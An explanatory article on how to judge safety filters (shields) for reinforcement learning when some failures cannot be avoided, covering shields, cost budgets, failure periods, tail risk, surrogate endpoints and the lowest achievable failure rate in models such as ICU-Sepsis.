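# Judging safety filters for reinforcement learning when some failures are unavoidable

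## Safety filters and why some failures remain

Reinforcement learning is machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The result is a policy, a rule that picks an action in each situation. Such policies can steer drones, robots and cars, and researchers have tried them on medical decisions such as insulin doses. A policy that earns a high reward overall may still occasionally pick a disastrous action. A safety filter is a second component that checks each action the policy picks before it is carried out, and replaces those it classifies as too dangerous.

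In some settings, no safety filter can prevent every failure. Some patients in intensive care, for example, die even with the best possible treatment. A test that required no deaths would therefore reject every filter on a treatment policy, good or bad.

### An agent beside lava

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) uses a small test world in which an agent has to walk across a grid to a goal. Some of the ground is slippery, and there is lava beside it. The state is the agent's position, and the actions are steps north, east, south and west. The reward is +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for ending up in the lava. On a slippery tile, the agent slides with probability 0.1 in the direction the tile tilts, whichever action it chose.

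These parts make up a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model in reinforcement learning. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward, and the probability of each next state given the present state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected total reward. In this world, failure means falling into the lava.

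### One filtered decision

Suppose the agent stands on firm ground, and the shortest way to the goal leads over one slippery tile that tilts towards the lava. The policy proposes the step onto that tile. A shield, which is a safety filter that decides from a model of the environment, then computes the risk of the proposal:

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V_min(s′)

The sum runs over every possible next state s′. P is the probability of reaching s′, and V_min(s′) is the probability of failure from there if the agent acts as safely as possible. The agent is certain to reach the tile, where it has a 0.1 chance of sliding into the lava whatever it does, so the risk of the step is 0.1. This exceeds the threshold of 0.01, so the shield rejects the step. The agent instead takes an action supplied by a fallback policy, such as a step along the firm ground. If the risk had been 0.01 or less, the shield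 would have allowed the original action.

Pranger and Könighofer let the user choose the fallback. It can be the safest action available, the permitted action that the policy rates highest, or a fixed action such as braking.

This arrangement corrects an action after the policy has chosen it. The alternative is masking, where the filter removes dangerous actions beforehand and the policy picks from the rest. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes both. Correction works even on a finished policy whose designers never planned for a filter. Masking needs a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions, but it leaves the final choice with the policy.

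When a filter corrects actions during training, the policy proposes one action but receives the reward for another. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, therefore advise crediting the reward to the action the agent actually took. Correction can still work well despite this mismatch. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared masking with two kinds of correction, one that substitutes some safe action and one that moves to the safe action closest to the original. All three methods kept a simulated pendulum and a simulated quadrotor safe, and substitution performed best on average over five learning algorithms.

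### Limits on average cost

Another very common approach changes what the policy learns, without filtering individual actions. A constrained Markov decision process assigns a cost to each step, for instance 1 whenever a robot exceeds a speed limit, and requires the expected total cost to stay within a set threshold. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam et al., 2017) applied this formulation to neural network policies.

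A policy can meet a budget on average cost and still far exceed that budget in some episodes. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) gives the example of a policy that incurs no cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, well within a budget of 25, but one episode in ten costs four times the budget. The budget also doesn't rule out any particular action. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a policy can satisfy the budget in expectation and still take isolated unsafe steps.

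Many of these methods multiply the cost by a weight that rises while the policy is over budget. The policy may break the constraint while the weight is still adapting, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). An advantage of the approach, as Krasowski and colleagues note, is that it needs no explicit model of the environment, since the policy learns about safety from experience. An engineer can train a policy under a budget and add a filter afterwards. But meeting a budget for mean cost is no evidence about the chance of at least one failure, which is what a filter is meant to lower.

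### The classical standard

Alshiekh and colleagues required a shield to be correct, meaning that the policy and shield together never violate the safety specification. They also required it to interfere as little as possible, blocking an action only if that action could lead to a violation.

To get both, they treat the environment as an opponent in a game. The computation marks the failure states and works backwards, repeatedly marking every state from which the environment can force the agent into a marked state, whatever the agent does. It stops when there are no new states to mark. The unmarked states form the "winning region", and the shield permits exactly those actions that are sure to keep the agent inside it.

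Their example is a 100-litre water tank. With the valve open, one to two litres flow in each second and up to one flows out. The valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add six litres with none flowing out. The tank can then never overflow, provided the inflow never exceeds two litres a second.

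Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, restate the standard as a requirement that the shield make every policy safe and leave every safe policy unchanged. A shield can do both when the permitted failure probability is zero; a later section covers the difficulties that arise at higher limits. However, their framework requires at least one safe policy to exist, which at a limit of zero means a policy that never fails.

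Even when a policy with no risk of failure exists, requiring it can reduce the agent's reward. In one demonstration in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a drone delivers a package past buildings, with a 5% chance in each cell that the wind pushes it off course. With a shield whose risk threshold was zero, the drone took the long way round and its final reward was lower. Shields that allowed a risk of 0.03 or 0.05 over 20 steps let it fly between the buildings, slightly further from the walls than the unshielded agent flew. The agent learned faster and earned more reward with either of these shields than with the zero-risk shield or no shield.

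### Why zero can be out of reach

The simplest reason some failures remain is chance. If the agent starts on the tilted tile instead of firm ground, every action carries a 0.1 chance of ending in lava, and no policy can lower that risk. Intensive-care patients are in much the same position because they are already ill before the first decision.

Könighofer and colleagues give the engineering examples of sensors and actuators that occasionally break and other aircraft that fly erratically. They add that a rare event becomes practically certain over a long enough time. If a failure has an independent probability of 0.001 at each step, it has a 63% chance of happening within 1,000 steps and a 99% chance within 5,000. Even a very safe system therefore cannot meet a requirement that it never fail, unless the specification limits that requirement to a stated period.

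Unbounded disturbances cause the same trouble in systems that move continuously. Many filters from control theory describe the safe region by a function h that is zero or positive inside it. At each step, the filter considers the controls that keep the next value of h at or above α times its present value, with α between 0 and 1, and picks the one closest to the proposed control. So h can shrink towards zero but never become negative. This works for a deterministic system. Versions of it also work when disturbances have a known maximum, but *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025) calls that assumption uncommon in practice. Normally distributed noise, the most common model of random error, has no maximum.

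Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues (2023) explain in *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* that, over infinite time, a system with unbounded disturbances leaves any bounded safe region with probability 1, because a large enough shock eventually arrives. They therefore bound the probability of leaving within a fixed number of steps. Krasowski and colleagues agree that hard guarantees are generally not achievable for such systems. Their survey still includes some methods for unbounded disturbances, because these would be provably safe if the disturbance were bounded. A method called "provably safe" in this literature may therefore be so only under that assumption.

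Hidden state is a subtler obstacle. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, give the example of switching on a light, which is harmless in most situations but not in a room with a gas leak. Their shield tracks every state that fits the observations so far, and permits an action only if the agent can stay safe afterwards whichever of those states it is in. This preserves the guarantee as long as such an action exists, but one may not exist. Suppose the same symptoms fit two conditions, the treatment for each is fatal in the other, and doing nothing is fatal in both. A doctor who has only the symptoms cannot save every patient, although one who knew the diagnosis could. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) therefore gives a weaker guarantee when the shield has no access to the true state,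 which is that after a permitted action, a safe way to continue very likely exists over a finite period.

The last reason some failures remain is that the filter's model may be incomplete. Könighofer and colleagues stress that a shield's guarantee is relative to its model. The shield cannot block a danger that the model omits. Carr and colleagues specify exactly what the model needs when a shield only has to avoid bad states. It must include every transition that happens, but its probabilities can be wrong and it can include transitions that never happen.

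The fallback can also be inadequate. When no action meets the threshold, Pranger and Könighofer's shield permits the least risky actions, while the method in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2022) switches to a default policy. If that default is poor, the filter can cause failures that the original policy would have avoided.

### Failures nobody could prevent, and failures the filter missed

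Only some of these causes make failures unavoidable. Chance and unbounded noise set a minimum failure rate that no policy can get below. Hidden state also sets a minimum, but only for policies with the same information, and a better sensor would lower it. Failures caused by a wrong model or a bad fallback should count against the filter, because a better filter would have prevented them.

Sorting individual failures this way is hard. Shperberg and colleagues describe a chain of states in which every action leads to the next state and the last state is a disaster. The error was the action that led into the chain, perhaps many steps earlier, rather than the final action, when the disaster was already unavoidable. Randomness makes the sorting harder, because a bad action may only sometimes lead to harm. An agent that steps onto the tilted tile needlessly can slide into the lava in exactly the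 same way as an agent that began there.

Some engineers deal with unavoidable failures by redefining failure. Krasowski and colleagues report that, in practice, specifications are often weakened to "legal" or "passive" safety, under which inevitable violations caused by others do not count against the agent. This works for a self-driving car that another driver hits from behind, but it helps much less with a patient, where there is usually no other party to blame and the question is whether a different dose an hour earlier would have changed the outcome. When chance is involved, comparing failure rates over many runs is more promising.

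Pranger and Könighofer's results on the slippery ground show why it matters to compare agents with and without a shield. They trained agents with masking shields at thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, and an agent without a shield, and averaged five runs of each. The shielded agents kept their distance from the lava and reached a high reward early in training, with few falls. The unshielded agent also reached a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training. All three would fail a test that allowed no falls, so that test would not distinguish the shielded agents from the unshielded one.

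We should expect a few falls when thresholds are above zero. Even if the risk of a fall were only 0.001 per episode, there would be about ten falls in 10,000 episodes, and the risk per episode can be higher because the threshold applies to each action separately. In the paper's second world, where the agent has to dodge a patrolling adversary, the shield's threshold was zero, which was sensible there, and the agent learned to avoid capture persistently. On the slippery ground, we can't tell from the number of falls which would have happened even under the safest possible policy and which a stricter shield would have prevented.

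A standard to replace "no failures ever" must first define what counts as a failure and over what period. It also needs an estimate of the lowest failure probability that any policy could reach. It should then measure how much the filter lowers the failure probability towards that minimum, compared with the same policy unfiltered, and whether the filter keeps to a limit set in advance. It should also check that the agent still reaches its goal, because a filter could achieve a perfect safety record by never letting the agent leave firm ground. When the evidence comes from a simulator, the standard should also consider how many runs are needed to support the conclusions and how well the results apply to a real patient.

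## What counts as a failure, and over what period

A treatment policy with a 0.1% failure rate could be very safe or very dangerous. It is very safe if one patient in a thousand dies during a stay in intensive care. But if the policy makes a decision every hour, and each decision carries a 0.1% risk of death, a patient has a 51% chance of dying within 30 days. Before comparing failure rates, an evaluator has to specify which event counts as a failure, the unit (a step, an episode or a day) and the period. An episode is one complete run, from a starting state to an end point such as discharge, death or a time limit.

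### How step risks add up

If each step carries an independent risk p of failure, the chance of completing n steps without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table shows the effect of a filter that cuts the risk per step from 0.1% to 0.05%. The third row assumes that the agent continues after a failure.

| Measure | Without the filter | With the filter | Change |
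|---|---|---|---|
| Risk per step | 0.1% | 0.05% | −50% |
| Failure probability over 1,000 steps | 63% | 39% | −38% |
| Expected number of failures in 1,000 steps | 1 | 0.5 | −50% |
| Mean time to first failure | 1,000 steps | 2,000 steps | +100% |

The failure probability falls by less than the step risk because some unfiltered episodes contain several failures, and preventing one still leaves the others. The gap grows with the period. The same filter lowers the failure probability by 49% over 100 steps, but by only 8% over 5,000 steps, from 99% to 92%. A developer could make the filter look good or nearly useless by choosing the period. The period should be based on the intended use, for example the length of a typical hospital stay.

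Real failures are rarely independent. A patient who has just had one episode of low blood pressure is more likely to have another. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, show that even without independence, the failure probability is never greater than the expected number of unsafe steps. The probability can be far smaller than that number. If one policy takes a single unsafe step in every episode, and another takes 100 unsafe steps in one episode out of 100 and none in the rest, both average one unsafe step per episode, but their failure probabilities are 100% and 1%. An evaluator who counts failures must also decide whether ten consecutive steps of low blood pressure are one failure or ten. This problem doesn't arise with death, which can happen only once per patient, so the expected number of deaths per patient equals the probability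 of death.

Accumulated risk matters especially for filters that check only the next moment, as many do so that they can run in real time. Wang, Jing and colleagues (2024) point out in *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning* that, under unbounded noise, such a filter can be very likely to keep the system safe at each step and still leave a high probability of failure over a long run.

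Steps can also differ in length. *MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) builds simulated patients from intensive-care records and lets some policies choose how long to wait before the next treatment decision. If one policy makes 200 decisions in four days and another makes 100, the first has half as many deaths per decision even when the same number of patients die. Counting failures per day, or per patient over a fixed number of days, avoids this problem. *MedGym* scores safety as a share of elapsed time for a similar reason.

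### Time to first failure

The distribution of the time to first failure gives the probability of failure over any period. Wang, Jing and colleagues explain that a system stays safe throughout a period exactly when its first exit from the safe region comes after the period ends. A graph of the share of episodes that have failed by each time therefore lets readers look up the failure rate for the period that matters to them.

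The mean time to failure is much less informative. At a risk of 0.1% per step, the mean is 1,000 steps, but about 10% of episodes fail within the first 105. If half of a group of patients die on day 1 and half on day 99, the mean is 50 days, the same as if everyone died on day 50. The failure time is unknown for episodes that end without a failure, and an evaluator who leaves them out will underestimate the mean.

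### Costs, severity and rare disasters

Training methods that limit accumulated cost usually multiply a cost t steps after the start by γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a failure at step 500 counts for less than 1% of a failure at the start. Discounting may help a learning algorithm, but a patient's death is equally serious whenever it happens, so an evaluation should use undiscounted totals.

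*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) notes that a limit on expected cost is not equivalent to a limit on failure probability, but can imply one if the cost is chosen suitably. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1, a budget of 0.01 for the mean undiscounted total keeps the failure probability at or below 1%, by the inequality above. But common benchmark tasks use a budget of 25 per episode, and the inequality then gives no useful limit, because its bound of 25 is greater than any probability can be.

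Severity weights let an evaluator count a death as worse than a brief spell of low blood glucose. Suppose two policies each treat 1,000 patients, with a weight of 1 for a mild failure and 100 for a death. Under policy A, 500 patients have one mild failure each. Under policy B, five patients die and nobody else has a failure.

| Measure | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with any failure | 50% | 0.5% |
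| Deaths | 0 | 5 |
| Mean cost per patient | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mean cost among the worst 10% of patients | 1 | 5 |
| Mean cost among the worst 1% of patients | 1 | 50 |

Policy B looks a hundred times better if every failure counts equally, but the two policies tie on mean cost. The tie depends on the weight given to a death. If a death counted for 1,000, policy B's mean cost would be ten times policy A's. The mathematics doesn't determine the right weight, so clinicians and patients have to choose it before anyone sees the results.

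The last two rows give the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the mean cost of the worst 10% or 1% of episodes. CVaR reveals the harm under policy B without any change to the weights. The harm shows less clearly at 10% than at 1%, because the worst 10% of policy B's patients include 95 who came to no harm, and they lower the mean.

*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* measured cost in the worst 10% of episodes (the tail) for five standard algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks, with 100 test episodes for each trained policy. The average tail cost was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Mean cost also exceeded the budget in all but one of the nine combinations of algorithm and task, so most of these failures were visible from the mean alone. Another navigation task is a better example of the mean hiding a failure. There, a method that penalised tail cost during training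 had a mean cost of 20, within the budget of 25, but a tail cost of 204. A tenth of 204 is about 20, so practically all the cost came from the worst tenth of episodes.

A tail measure is a useful addition to mean cost, but it still combines different harms into one number. When some failures are fatal, it is better to report the probability of death separately, alongside any weighted cost.

### Failures in training and after deployment

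A policy changes throughout training, and it often tries random actions to learn. The number of training failures is therefore a total across many versions of the policy. After deployment the policy is usually fixed, so its failure probability applies to that single version.

Whether failures during training or after deployment matter more depends on where the training happens. If a robot learns by walking around a laboratory, each fall can break it. A treatment policy that learns in a simulator harms nobody during training, so its evaluators should care about failures after deployment. A low failure count in training is weak evidence that few will occur after deployment, because the finished policy may face different patients and may no longer have the same filter.

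Some methods aim for safety throughout training. Mestres and colleagues prove that if the first policy is safe, every policy their algorithm produces over a given number of updates is very likely to stay within the safety limit, apart from a margin for estimation error. The guaranteed probability falls with each update, so risk can accumulate over updates as it does over steps.

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) presents Dyna-SAuR, a method for directly reducing the number of failures in training. It first learns a model of the environment from existing data, then trains a safety filter inside that model to avoid failures and situations where the model's predictions are uncertain. As the filtered policy collects more data, the model becomes reliable in more situations, and the next filter can permit more actions.

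The filter is meant to keep the system in viable states. A state is viable if some policy can avoid failure for the next T steps with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small tolerated risk. In the paper's example, a car is on a slope and its engine is too weak to climb back up. The car has not crashed yet, but its state is not viable because no way of driving can prevent the crash.

T has to be finite because no state would be viable over an infinite period under unbounded noise. In the experiments, a discount factor of 0.99 gave the filter an effective horizon of 100 steps on average, but an episode could last 500 steps, so even a filter that kept the system viable over its horizon would not guarantee a safe episode.

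Eisele and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the expected time to failure. The filter earns a reward of 1 for each step in safe, well-modelled territory and a penalty of 1/(1 − γ) when it leaves, which ends the run. A run that lasts T_F steps therefore has a discounted total of (1 − 2γ^T_F)/(1 − γ). Each extra step adds less to this total than the one before, so the average total over many runs cannot exceed the total for a run of average length. Writing Q for the expected total from the present state and rearranging gives:

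E[T_F] ≥ log_γ((1 − Q(1 − γ)) / 2)

With γ = 0.99, Q lies between −100 and 100, and a Q of 90 implies an expected time to failure of at least 298 steps. But this bound doesn't rule out early failures, because a state with a 5% chance of immediate failure and no later risk also has a Q of 90. The bound also applies to the true Q, whereas the algorithm has only an estimate learned inside an imperfect model.

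The experiments used two simulated tasks. In CartPole, a cart had to reach a target near the end of its track while balancing a pole, and it failed if it left the track or the pole tilted too far. In Walker, a two-legged robot failed if its torso tilted too far or its body was too low or too high. The usual Walker task has no upper height limit, so some normally acceptable jumps counted as failures.

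On both tasks, Dyna-SAuR had at least two orders of magnitude fewer training failures than three other methods, one of which had no safety mechanism. On CartPole, it had at most one failure in each of ten training runs. The paper shows the other methods' counts only as curves on a logarithmic scale. With so few failures on one side, a small change in the count can greatly change the ratio. If Dyna-SAuR had five failures in total, five more would have halved it. The count itself is more informative, and it is very low for a policy that is still learning.

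The failure count also starts only after the initial data has been collected. Dyna-SAuR needed 30,000 steps of this data for CartPole and 4,000,000 for Walker, all collected without safety constraints. The Walker figure is 100 times the number of steps in one round of filtered training. The comparison between methods is still reasonable, because the others received the same data or an equal number of uncounted steps. But for a real robot with no existing data, the initial phase could cause most of the damage.

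### Events that stand in for death

Deaths can be too rare to count in a small study, and a simulator may not model them at all. Evaluators then often use a surrogate, a measurement they expect to change with the outcome they care about. The sepsis version of the MedGym benchmark measures safety as the share of time that a patient's blood lactate stays below 4 mmol/L. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and high lactate can be a sign that tissues are short of oxygen. The benchmark scores organ dysfunction separately.

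These two scores, neither of which is a count of deaths, can move in opposite directions. When Wang, Kawano and colleagues trained policies on groups of similar patients, flexible treatment timing slightly improved the average organ dysfunction score, from 7.23 to 7.16 (lower is better), but the share of time with safe lactate fell from 91% to 88%. These differences are only weak evidence of a conflict, because they are small compared with the variation between patients and each policy came from a single training run.

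Lactate is worth watching because patients whose lactate fell were more likely to survive in many studies, which *The value of blood lactate kinetics in critically ill patients* (2016) lists. However, *Reconsidering lactate as a sepsis risk biomarker* (2017) argues that such studies fit two explanations equally well. Lowering lactate may help patients survive, or lactate may fall in patients who are recovering for other reasons. If the second is true, a policy could lower lactate without saving anyone.

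In a randomised trial described in the review *Dichloroacetate for Cancer Treatment* (2024), the drug dichloroacetate reduced lactate in arterial blood by 20% or more but had no clear advantage over placebo. An evaluator who defined failure as high lactate would have called the treatment a success.

Pursuing the surrogate may even do harm. *A lactate-targeted resuscitation strategy may be associated with higher mortality* (2020) reanalysed a septic shock trial, looking at patients whose skin circulation was already normal. When doctors aimed to lower lactate, these patients received more interventions, such as fluids and drugs to support circulation, and more of them died than when doctors were guided by skin circulation. The result is tentative because the researchers chose this comparison after the trial. But a learned policy rewarded for low lactate could easily make the same mistake and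 keep treating a patient who no longer needs it.

Evaluators can still report lactate, as long as they describe the result as less time with high lactate, not fewer deaths. The same caution applies to simulated insulin treatment, where a common score is the share of time that blood glucose stays within a target range.

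## The lowest failure rate any policy could reach

After choosing the failure event and the period, an evaluator needs to find V_min, the failure probability of the safest possible policy. For example, in the children's board game First Orchard, players try to pick all the fruit before a raven reaches the trees. A die decides each move unless it shows a basket, which lets the players pick any fruit. Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, computed that the best strategy wins 63% of games. If losing is the failure event, V_min is therefore 37%, and a strategy that loses 38% of games is close to the best possible.

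V_min is the lowest probability of failure that any policy can achieve, including policies that act at random or remember the past. Heck and colleagues note that there is always one policy that achieves this minimum from every state. V_max is the highest probability of failure under any policy. Failure is often certain over unlimited time, so V_min is informative only for a fixed period or for episodes that end on their own.

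### Finding the minimum by hand

Take an invented disease with three states: ill, recovered and dead. Every four hours, a doctor gives each ill patient one of two treatments.

| Treatment | Dies | Recovers | Stays ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 5% | 20% | 75% |
| Strong | 15% | 85% | 0% |

V_min is 1 for a dead patient and 0 for a recovered one. For an ill patient, it is the smaller of the two treatments' risks:

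V_min(ill) = min(0.05 + 0.75 · V_min(ill), 0.15)

The first term describes the gentle treatment, which kills 5% of patients within four hours and leaves 75% ill and facing the same choice again. Because V_min(ill) appears on both sides of the equation, dynamic programming solves it by repeated substitution. A starting guess of 0 gives 0.05 on the right-hand side. Substituting 0.05 gives 0.0875, and further rounds give 0.116, 0.137 and 0.15, where the value stops changing.

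V_min is therefore 15%, and the safest policy is the strong treatment, even though it is three times as risky in the first four hours. Under the gentle treatment, patients face the 5% risk repeatedly, and 20% eventually die.

The nth intermediate value is the lowest possible chance of death within n four-hour blocks. For any period up to 16 hours, the gentle treatment has the lower death rate, because many of the patients it will fail to save are still ill when the period ends. An evaluator who counted deaths over only 16 hours would find a minimum of 13.7% and favour the wrong treatment.

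This method, called value iteration, approaches V_min from below, so stopping early makes the minimum look lower than it is. Until about a decade ago, popular software had no reliable stopping rule, according to *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024). The solution was to run a second calculation that starts at 1 and decreases. V_min lies between the two values, and the program stops when they are close enough. *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2021) gives typical tolerances of one part in a thousand or a million. In the example, the upper value reaches 0.15 in the first round, and the lower value reaches the same value in the fifth.

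A probabilistic model checker is a program that solves such equations for every state of a large model. Heck and colleagues needed less than a second to compute V_min, even for a model with about 87,000 states. But V_min was zero at the start of all four of their test environments, so every failure there was avoidable, which makes them an easier test than a model of intensive care.

### Deaths in the ICU-Sepsis model

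Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024) built *ICU-Sepsis*, a Markov decision process, from the records of about 17,000 sepsis patients. They intended it as a benchmark for learning algorithms and explicitly not as a guide to treatment. They divided each hospital stay into four-hour blocks and described the patient in each block by 47 features, such as vital signs and laboratory values. A clustering algorithm grouped similar blocks into states. The model has 716 states, three of which mark the end of an episode. Its 25 actions combine five dose levels of intravenous fluid with five of vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. The transition probabilities come from counting how often each move occurred in the records. For example, if doctors gave a treatment 40 times in one state and the patient moved to a certain other state ten of those times, the probability of that move is 0.25.

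Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, ran a model checker on this benchmark. He added a starting state from which patients enter the model in the same proportions as in the records, so the results are averages over all admitted patients. The best possible policy has a survival probability of 0.8751 and the worst 0.633, so no policy in the model can reduce the death rate below 12.49%.

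| Policy | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Safest possible | 12.49% |
| Clinicians' own policy, estimated from the records | 22% |
| Random treatment | 22% |
| Most dangerous possible | 36.7% |

Random treatment does as well as the clinicians because the model contains only treatments that doctors gave more than 20 times in the same state. If a policy picks any other treatment, the model replaces it with a random permitted one. Even the most dangerous policy in the table therefore uses only treatments that doctors gave regularly, and a real policy could do far worse.

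Gross also computed minimums for other events. He labelled a state as high organ dysfunction if its SOFA score, a standard measure of organ failure, was in the top quarter, and as low blood pressure if its mean pressure was in the bottom quarter.

| Event | Lowest achievable probability |
|---|---|
| Low blood pressure | 52.74% |
| High organ dysfunction | 44.28% |
| High organ dysfunction and high lactate together | 20.47% |
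| "Septic shock" (high organ dysfunction and low blood pressure together) | 18.65% |
| Death without high organ dysfunction beforehand | 5.04% |

The shock label is cruder than the clinical diagnosis, which also depends on lactate and on whether the patient needs vasopressors. These minimums include patients who are already in such a state on admission, which no later treatment could have prevented. Each minimum also comes from a separate calculation, so there may be no single policy that achieves them all. A low value in the last row is not necessarily good, because a policy could lower it by letting patients' organs fail before they die.

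### The share of avoidable failures removed

With V_min known, an evaluator can calculate how much of the possible improvement a filter achieves:

share of avoidable failures removed = (p_without − p_with) / (p_without − V_min)

Here p_without is the policy's failure probability without the filter, and p_with is its failure probability with the filter. The share is 1 if the filter reduces failures to the minimum, 0 if it makes no difference, and negative if it increases them.

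Suppose a policy in the ICU-Sepsis model has a death rate of 20%, and adding a filter lowers it to 15%.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute fall | 20% − 15% | 5 percentage points |
| Fall as a share of all deaths | 5 / 20 | 25% |
| Share of avoidable deaths removed | 5 / (20 − 12.49) | 67% |

Out of 1,000 patients, 200 die without the filter and 150 with it, while about 125 would die under the safest policy. The filter therefore prevents 50 of the roughly 75 avoidable deaths. Someone who knew only that deaths fell by 25% might conclude that the filter fails to prevent most of the deaths it should.

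An alternative is to label each failure as avoidable or not. *EvoPlan* (2026) does this for a robot that navigates among people. It counts a collision as avoidable if, just before contact, the robot was moving forward and the person was close in front of it, so that stopping would have prevented the collision. With one navigation policy, a shield cut avoidable collisions by 82%, from 241 to 44 in 1,839 episodes. Total collisions fell by only 51%, from 696 to 341.

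But 158 of the 355 fewer collisions came from a "mixed" category, in which the paths of the robot and the person crossed. Many mixed collisions must have been avoidable too, since they became much rarer with the shield. V_min takes the whole sequence of decisions into account, unlike a label based on the last moment, but it needs a model of the environment, whereas labelling needs only a log of each episode.

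### When little is left to gain

The share becomes unstable when the policy is already close to the minimum. Choudhary and colleagues trained five standard learning algorithms on ICU-Sepsis. The death rate was 21% under Sarsa, the weakest, and 14% under PPO, one of the two best. A filter could lower Sarsa's death rate by at most 8.5 percentage points and PPO's by at most 1.5. In a test on 1,000 simulated patients, one death more or fewer would change the share by about 1 percentage point for Sarsa and about 7 for PPO.

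Even rounding matters when PPO's death rate is this close to the minimum. Its reported survival rate of 0.86 could be anything from 0.855 to 0.865. If a filter brought PPO's deaths down to 13%, it would have removed 75% of the avoidable deaths if the survival rate was 0.855, but only 50% if it was 0.865.

If the policy is exactly at the minimum, the formula divides by zero. *One More Turn, Less Regret* uses a score of the same form to judge when language models should ask clarifying questions, and adds a small constant to the denominator to keep the calculation stable. But near the minimum, the result then depends mostly on that constant. It is better to report all three probabilities, and to leave out the share when the gap between p_without and V_min is small compared with its uncertainty.

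A very bad policy distorts the share in the other direction. Suppose again that the death rate with the filter is 15% in both of the following cases. The share removed is 67% if the policy alone had a death rate of 20%, but 90% if it was the most dangerous policy in the model. Developers should therefore test the filter on a policy that someone would want to use.

### The minimum belongs to the model

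The figure of 12.49% applies to one model of sepsis, and a modest change to the model can alter it substantially. Choudhary and colleagues used the same patient records to build another version, which included treatments doctors had given more than 5 times in a state, instead of more than 20. The lowest achievable death rate fell from about 12% to 4%. In this version, the invented filter would remove only 31% of avoidable deaths.

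Choudhary and colleagues suspect that some rare treatments had good outcomes by chance and that the optimal policy exploited them. To check, they removed treatments from both models at random and measured survival again, 32 times for each policy. The results varied more in the model with rare treatments, as one would expect if its policies depended on a few lucky cases. Any search for the safest policy favours treatments whose risk the data happen to underestimate. This tends to make the estimated V_min too low, which makes the share removed look smaller than it is.

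Clustering can cause the opposite error. If one state combines patients who need different treatments, a policy in the model must treat them all alike. A doctor who could tell them apart might achieve a lower death rate than the model's minimum.

First Orchard shows how sensitive the minimum can be to small errors in the probabilities. Volk and colleagues let each die face's probability vary by up to 1/36 from its normal 1/6. The lowest achievable loss rate then ranged from 20% to 57%, a much larger effect than the players' strategy had. Some shields allow for such errors by assuming the worst probabilities consistent with the data, as in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

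In the ICU-Sepsis model, about 43% of deaths under the clinicians' policy are avoidable, but a clinical review of real deaths produced a much lower estimate. Rhee, Jones and colleagues (2019), in *Prevalence, Underlying Causes, and Preventability of Sepsis-Associated Mortality*, examined 300 deaths of patients with sepsis in six US hospitals and judged 36 of them, or 12%, to be at least possibly preventable with better hospital care.

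The two figures don't measure quite the same thing. Rhee and colleagues compared each patient's care with the best current practice, whereas V_min is the minimum over all policies in the model. Some of their patients never needed intensive care, and 40% had a condition on admission, most often end-stage cancer, that qualified them for hospice. The hospitals also followed sepsis guidelines more closely than most, according to a commentary that *Patient characteristics in sepsis-related deaths* cites, so more deaths may be preventable elsewhere. Still, the size of the gap is a good reason not to treat 12.49% as a fact about sepsis.

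### What the agent can see and what the fallback can do

V_min is normally calculated for a policy that has access to the state. An agent with less information may have a higher minimum. Volk and colleagues analysed a version of First Orchard in which another player steals some fruit before the game starts. The lowest loss rate is 33.4% for players who know what is left on each tree and 34.0% for players who don't.

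The difference could be much larger in medicine. The doctor in the earlier example cannot distinguish two conditions, and the treatment for each is fatal to patients with the other. If the two conditions are equally common, the lowest achievable death rate is 50% for this doctor and zero for someone who knows the diagnosis.

The minimum for a partly informed agent is also much harder to compute. When the agent has full information, the computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the model. *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (2026) explains that when states are hidden and the task has no time limit, no algorithm can in general approximate the best achievable probability even to within a third. Evaluators can still use the full-information value if they say that the agent's true minimum may be higher.

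A filter is even more limited because it can only choose between the policy's proposal and the fallback's action. Its minimum failure rate comes from the same equation, restricted to those two actions in each state. In the invented disease example, if both the policy and the fallback use the gentle treatment, no filter can reduce deaths below 20%, although V_min is 15%. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Robot Trajectories in the Presence of Moving Obstacles* (2024) describes the same limit in a filter that simulates its backup policy before allowing an action. If the robot starts in a position from which the backup policy leads to a collision, the filter cannot guarantee safety.

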